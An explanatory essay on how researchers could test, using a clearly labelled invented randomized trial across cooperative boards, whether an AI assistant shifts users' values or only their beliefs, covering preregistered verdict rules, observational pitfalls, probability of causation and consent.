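The board cannot settle Ruth's case by studying five people, but the company that makes the assistant could study many boards like hers. Suppose it hires researchers to find out whether the assistant makes members care more about low prices. Hardly anyone values a low price for its own sake, so the researchers define the goal as keeping food affordable for customers with little money. The study and all its data are invented.

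### Two versions of the assistant

The researchers recruit 370 cooperatives that are about to start using the assistant. Each has a five-member board, for a total of 1,850 people. For seven months, a randomly chosen half of the boards use the assistant as the company normally supplies it. The other half use a version that still lists prices, because boards need them to plan purchases, but doesn't comment on what customers can afford.

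In the closest real precedent, Kalla added covert arguments to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers in this study instead remove a topic, so they can measure the influence of what the assistant ordinarily says about it. To measure the effect of having an assistant at all, they would need a third group of boards without one.

The researchers assign whole boards because members of a board talk to each other. If Ruth had one version and Omar the other, she might tell him what hers had said. This costs some precision, since people on the same board tend to have similar views:

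effective sample = number of people / (1 + (board size − 1) × correlation within boards)

With a correlation of 0.05, the 1,850 members provide as much information as about 1,540 unrelated people. That gives the study a 98 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 SD, which the researchers decide beforehand is the smallest change that would worry them.

### What members do, and in what order

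At the start, members rate how much each of eight goals matters to them and answer some trade-off questions. The main measurements come seven months later, in this order:

1. Members divide $10, which they earned by completing the first survey, among two charities that make groceries cheaper for poor households and two animal sanctuaries. They do this privately on a payment company's website, and the researchers see only a code number. Neither version of the assistant ever mentions the charities or the task.
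2. Two days later, members choose between pairs of purchasing plans for an imaginary cooperative. Each question states the outcomes as certain. One plan might save 200 poor households $4 a week, while the other gives 500 hens an outdoor run.
3. Members rate the eight goals again.
4. They estimate some facts, such as the share of their customers who struggle to pay for food.
5. They repeat the trade-offs and ratings after reading that the researchers expect higher answers than usual, or lower ones. The researchers use these answers to calculate demand-robust bounds.

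The part involving money comes first because the questions about priorities could reveal what the study is about. The instructions about expected answers would certainly reveal it, so they come last.

Asking members whether the assistant influenced them would be a poor substitute for these measures. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities had shifted.

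Four weeks later, a different organization sends members a follow-up survey disguised as one about local shopping, an approach suggested in a World Bank blog. The survey includes the affordability rating and some new trade-offs. During those four weeks, every board uses the version that doesn't discuss affordability, so any remaining difference should come from the earlier months.

Before agreeing to take part, members learn that the study compares versions of an assistant that discuss different topics, that the study may affect their priorities, and that they may receive surveys they won't recognize as part of it. The researchers don't say which goal they are studying. They promise that the assistant will never see the answers, so members have nothing to gain by exaggerating.

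### Why the rule comes first

The company is paying for this study and would prefer a finding that its product changes nobody's values, while members like Omar gain if the assistant is blamed. Either side could probably find a measure that supports the result it wants, so the researchers publish their rule for reaching a verdict before anyone sees the data.

Suppose they had five independent measures, tested each at the usual 5 percent level, and blamed the assistant if any of them showed a change. If the assistant had no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

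1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

They could instead require all five measures to show a change. But if each has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, the chance that all five do is:

0.80⁵ = 0.33

So researchers using the first rule would wrongly blame a harmless assistant almost a quarter of the time, and those using the second would miss a real change two-thirds of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of meeting the second rule, they would need a 96 percent chance of detecting the change on each measure, which takes about 70 percent more participants. Both problems are milder when the measures are correlated.

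Testing each measure at 1 percent would keep the overall false alarm rate just under 5 percent. But the measures differ in what they can show, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't change that. Even if the p-value is very small, extra gifts to a grocery charity could come entirely from new beliefs rather than changed values.

Drug trials have a similar problem, because a drug can affect several symptoms. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), tells companies to specify all their main outcomes and analyses in advance. One method it describes is to test outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. In its example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59, so the second doesn't count, even though its p-value is 0.001.

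A fixed order suits the question about values well, because one measure can come closer than the others to answering it. The researchers adopt this rule:

1. **Trade-offs with stated outcomes.** This is the primary measure because it holds beliefs fixed. The two groups must differ significantly, and the demand-robust lower bound must be above zero. Otherwise the study has not shown a change in values.
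2. **The private allocation.** Members who used the ordinary assistant must give significantly more to the grocery charities. Otherwise the study has shown a change in stated priorities, but not that members act on it.
3. **Persistence.** The difference in trade-offs must still be significant in the disguised follow-up. Otherwise the study has shown only a shift that may have passed.

Only a result that passes all three steps counts as a change in values, which makes real changes easier to miss. If each step had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change and the steps were independent, all three would detect it only 51 percent of the time. That is a reason to recruit many boards and to report which steps a result passed, not just whether it passed overall.

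The researchers also plan to test separately whether the assistant changed members' ratings or gifts for any reason, using a 2.5 percent significance level for each outcome.

A rule like this still allows researchers to look for unexpected results. Hackenburg and colleagues first compared effects on attitudes with effects on petition signing in an exploratory analysis, then preregistered the comparison for their second study. The experiment by Teng and colleagues could not have passed even the first step, because it had no measure that held beliefs about the cases constant.

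### The verdict on the first set of data

After seven months, members who used the ordinary assistant rate affordability 0.30 SD higher than the others. The demand-robust lower bound is 0.17 SD, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole difference. These members also give $0.40 more of their $10 to the grocery charities (standard error $0.15, 95 percent interval $0.11 to $0.69, p = 0.008).

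In the disguised follow-up, their ratings are still 0.12 SD higher (0.01 to 0.23). That is 40 percent of the original difference, about the same share that remained a month after the political conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied in 2025.

The result fails the first step because the two groups choose almost alike when they know exactly what each plan would do for households and hens. The difference on these trade-offs is only 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15. Members said they cared more, gave real money in private and still gave higher ratings a month later, but those findings are not enough to show that the assistant changed their values.

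The answers about facts suggest why, because members who used the ordinary assistant think 31 percent of their customers struggle to pay for food, while the other group thinks 22 percent do. Someone who learns that more people need help can rate affordability higher and give more to a grocery charity while caring no more about each household than before. Facts about impact may have raised donations in a similar way in the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

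The researchers ran a pilot to check whether the trade-off questions were too crude to register a change, and food bank volunteers and sanctuary volunteers differed by 0.9 SD. Members might also have ignored the stated outcomes and relied on their own beliefs, but that can't easily explain why the difference was so small. The members who used the ordinary assistant believed affordability was the more urgent problem, so relying on their beliefs would have pushed the trade-off result up toward the ratings.

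Chance is a more serious concern. If demand effects inflated the ratings as much as the bound allows, the gap between 0.30 and 0.05 shrinks to 0.12, which could be due to chance. The unadjusted gap is more than three times its standard error, even if the two measures are unrelated.

The assistant changed members' answers and giving, probably through their beliefs, but the study has not shown a change in values. A change in values of 0.20 SD, the size the researchers had said would worry them, is unlikely, but one of 0.10 SD remains possible. The company should next check the figures the assistant gave. If 31 percent is about right, members learned something useful about their customers, but if it is far too high, the company should correct it.

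### Data that would reverse the verdict

Now suppose the ratings and the gifts come out exactly as before, but the trade-offs and the beliefs do not.

| Difference between the groups (all data invented) | First set of data | Second set of data |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of affordability | +0.30 SD, lower bound 0.17 | The same |
| Private allocation | +$0.40 of $10 | The same |
| Rating four weeks later | +0.12 SD | The same |
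| Trade-offs with stated outcomes | +0.05 SD (−0.05 to 0.15) | +0.28 SD (0.18 to 0.38), lower bound 0.15 |
| Trade-offs four weeks later | +0.02 SD (−0.09 to 0.13) | +0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.25) |
| Estimated share of customers who struggle to pay | 31% and 22% | 23% and 22% |
| Verdict | Change in values not shown | Change in values shown |

This time the two groups believe nearly the same things about their customers but choose differently when the outcomes are certain. Members who used the ordinary assistant give up more hen welfare to save poor households money. The result passes the first step, the allocation passes the second, and the trade-offs still differ four weeks later. The researchers can reasonably conclude that what the assistant said about affordability made members care more about it, at least compared with an assistant that didn't discuss it.

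The first three rows alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart, even though they include a private gift of real money and a disguised follow-up.

If the trade-off difference had instead been 0.28 SD at first and 0.02 SD after four weeks, the result would have failed the last step. The conversations would probably have changed what was on members' minds when they answered, as in the short-lived shift Rahman and colleagues measured.

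### When there was no random assignment

Many companies will have given everyone the same assistant before anyone thinks of studying it. They can still learn from the next change they make if they plan it well.

One option is a staged rollout. Suppose the company can set up only 60 boards a month. If it draws the order at random, the rollout is an experiment for as long as some boards are still waiting, because those boards are a fair comparison group. If it serves boards in the order they signed up, researchers have to compare how much each group's ratings change. Say ratings of affordability rise by 0.30 SD on the early boards and by 0.12 SD on the waiting boards. The estimated effect is 0.18 SD, which is valid only if both groups would have changed equally without the assistant. That assumption could fail if boards that were starting to worry about prices signed up first. Researchers can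 check whether the two groups changed in parallel in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

Another option is a holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old version when everyone else gets the new one. This is a real experiment, but companies like to keep holdouts small. If only 5 percent of the 1,850 members were in the holdout, the standard error would be more than twice as large as with an even split.

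Without either of these, researchers may end up comparing heavy users of an assistant with light users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week chatbot study in which the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effects, while people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes, because people who were already doing badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Similarly, members who often ask about cheap suppliers probably already cared about prices.

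Researchers can adjust for such differences, but advertising research suggests they shouldn't expect too much from the adjustment. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook and tried to recover the results without the comparison groups. They compared people who had seen an advertisement with people who happened not to, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user.

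| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Median estimate without randomization (better method) |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% |

The better of their two methods overstated the typical effect by a factor of roughly three to five. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistics, because Facebook doesn't record everything that determines who sees which advertisement. That factor won't apply to assistants, but studies of them face the same problem, because nobody records everything that leads a person to ask about prices on a particular evening. A study without randomization should therefore support at most a verdict such as "members who used the assistant more came to care more about affordability", and leave the cause open.

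### What the study can tell the board about Ruth

Suppose 15 percent of members who used the ordinary assistant moved low prices to first place, as Ruth did, compared with 10 percent of the others. Even the randomized study would then give only a loose estimate of the chance that the assistant caused Ruth's move.

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, give a lower limit for questions like this, which often come up in court:

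probability of causation ≥ 1 − 1 / risk ratio

The risk ratio here is 15/10, or 1.5, so the probability is at least one in three. Out of every 100 members like Ruth, 15 moved prices to first place, and at most 10 of those would have done so anyway. At least five of the 15 therefore did so because of the assistant. The number could be as high as 15 if the assistant's comments discouraged everyone who would have moved prices to first place without them. If the comments never discourage anyone from doing so, the probability is exactly one in three.

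The lower limit is above one half only when the risk ratio is greater than two. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, 30 percent of headaches go away within half an hour with aspirin and 12 percent without it. If Ann took aspirin and her headache went away, the chance that the aspirin cured it is at least 60 percent. If the ratio is below two, we can't tell from the data whether the chance is above or below one half.

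All this assumes that Ruth resembles the members in the study. The board could also read her chat logs to see whether her remarks about prices changed just after the assistant raised the subject. But *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that evidence about the steps between a cause and its effect may narrow the limits only modestly, even under ideal conditions. And if the assistant did cause Ruth's move, it could still have done so by changing her beliefs rather than her values.

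The study can help the board decide what to do about the assistant, which affects all five members, but the board shouldn't use it as a reason to overrule Ruth.

### Consent when the treatment may change values

One such study went badly when University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written messages on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), critics objected that the users had not given informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university later said the researchers would not publish their results and its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before similar experiments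 in future.

The cooperative study also needs some secrecy, because members who knew the goal could adjust their answers. Researchers can ask members to consent to this by telling them at the start that they are in a study, that it may affect their priorities, and that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar in the petition experiments. The AI did not reveal that it was trying to persuade, but participants had given informed consent and the researchers debriefed them afterward.

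The treatment here is also an assistant that the boards were about to use anyway, which is easier to justify than one built to persuade. Still, seven months is a long time to expose people to an influence that might be harmful, so someone independent of the company should check the data halfway through and be able to end the study. Because this check adds another chance of a false alarm, that person should stop the study for a difference in trade-offs only if the evidence is very strong, say a p-value below 0.001.

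The researchers have to delay the full debriefing until after the disguised follow-up, and they should also debrief people who dropped out. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study in which people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, is a good model. Its researchers debriefed everyone, including those who had completed only part of the study, told them which version they had used and why, and let them have their data permanently removed. The cooperative's members should also be able to have their answers to the disguised survey permanently removed.

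A debriefing can correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues reversed the conspiracy beliefs that their AI had induced, but they did not test whether a correction can undo a change in values. If Ruth now cares more about poor households than about hens, the researchers have no false claim to retract. They could argue for her old priorities, but then they would be trying to influence her values themselves.

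Asking her whether she is glad of the change doesn't settle it either, because she would answer with the values she has now. The researchers could ask each member at the start what should happen if the study finds that the assistant changed their priorities. Ruth might want her old ranking back or prefer to keep the new one. At the debriefing, she would see that instruction next to her old and new answers. If she no longer agrees with it, she should be able to overrule it, because otherwise the study would hold her to the values she had when she signed up. The researchers might first ask her to wait a month, during which the assistant doesn't discuss the goal with her.
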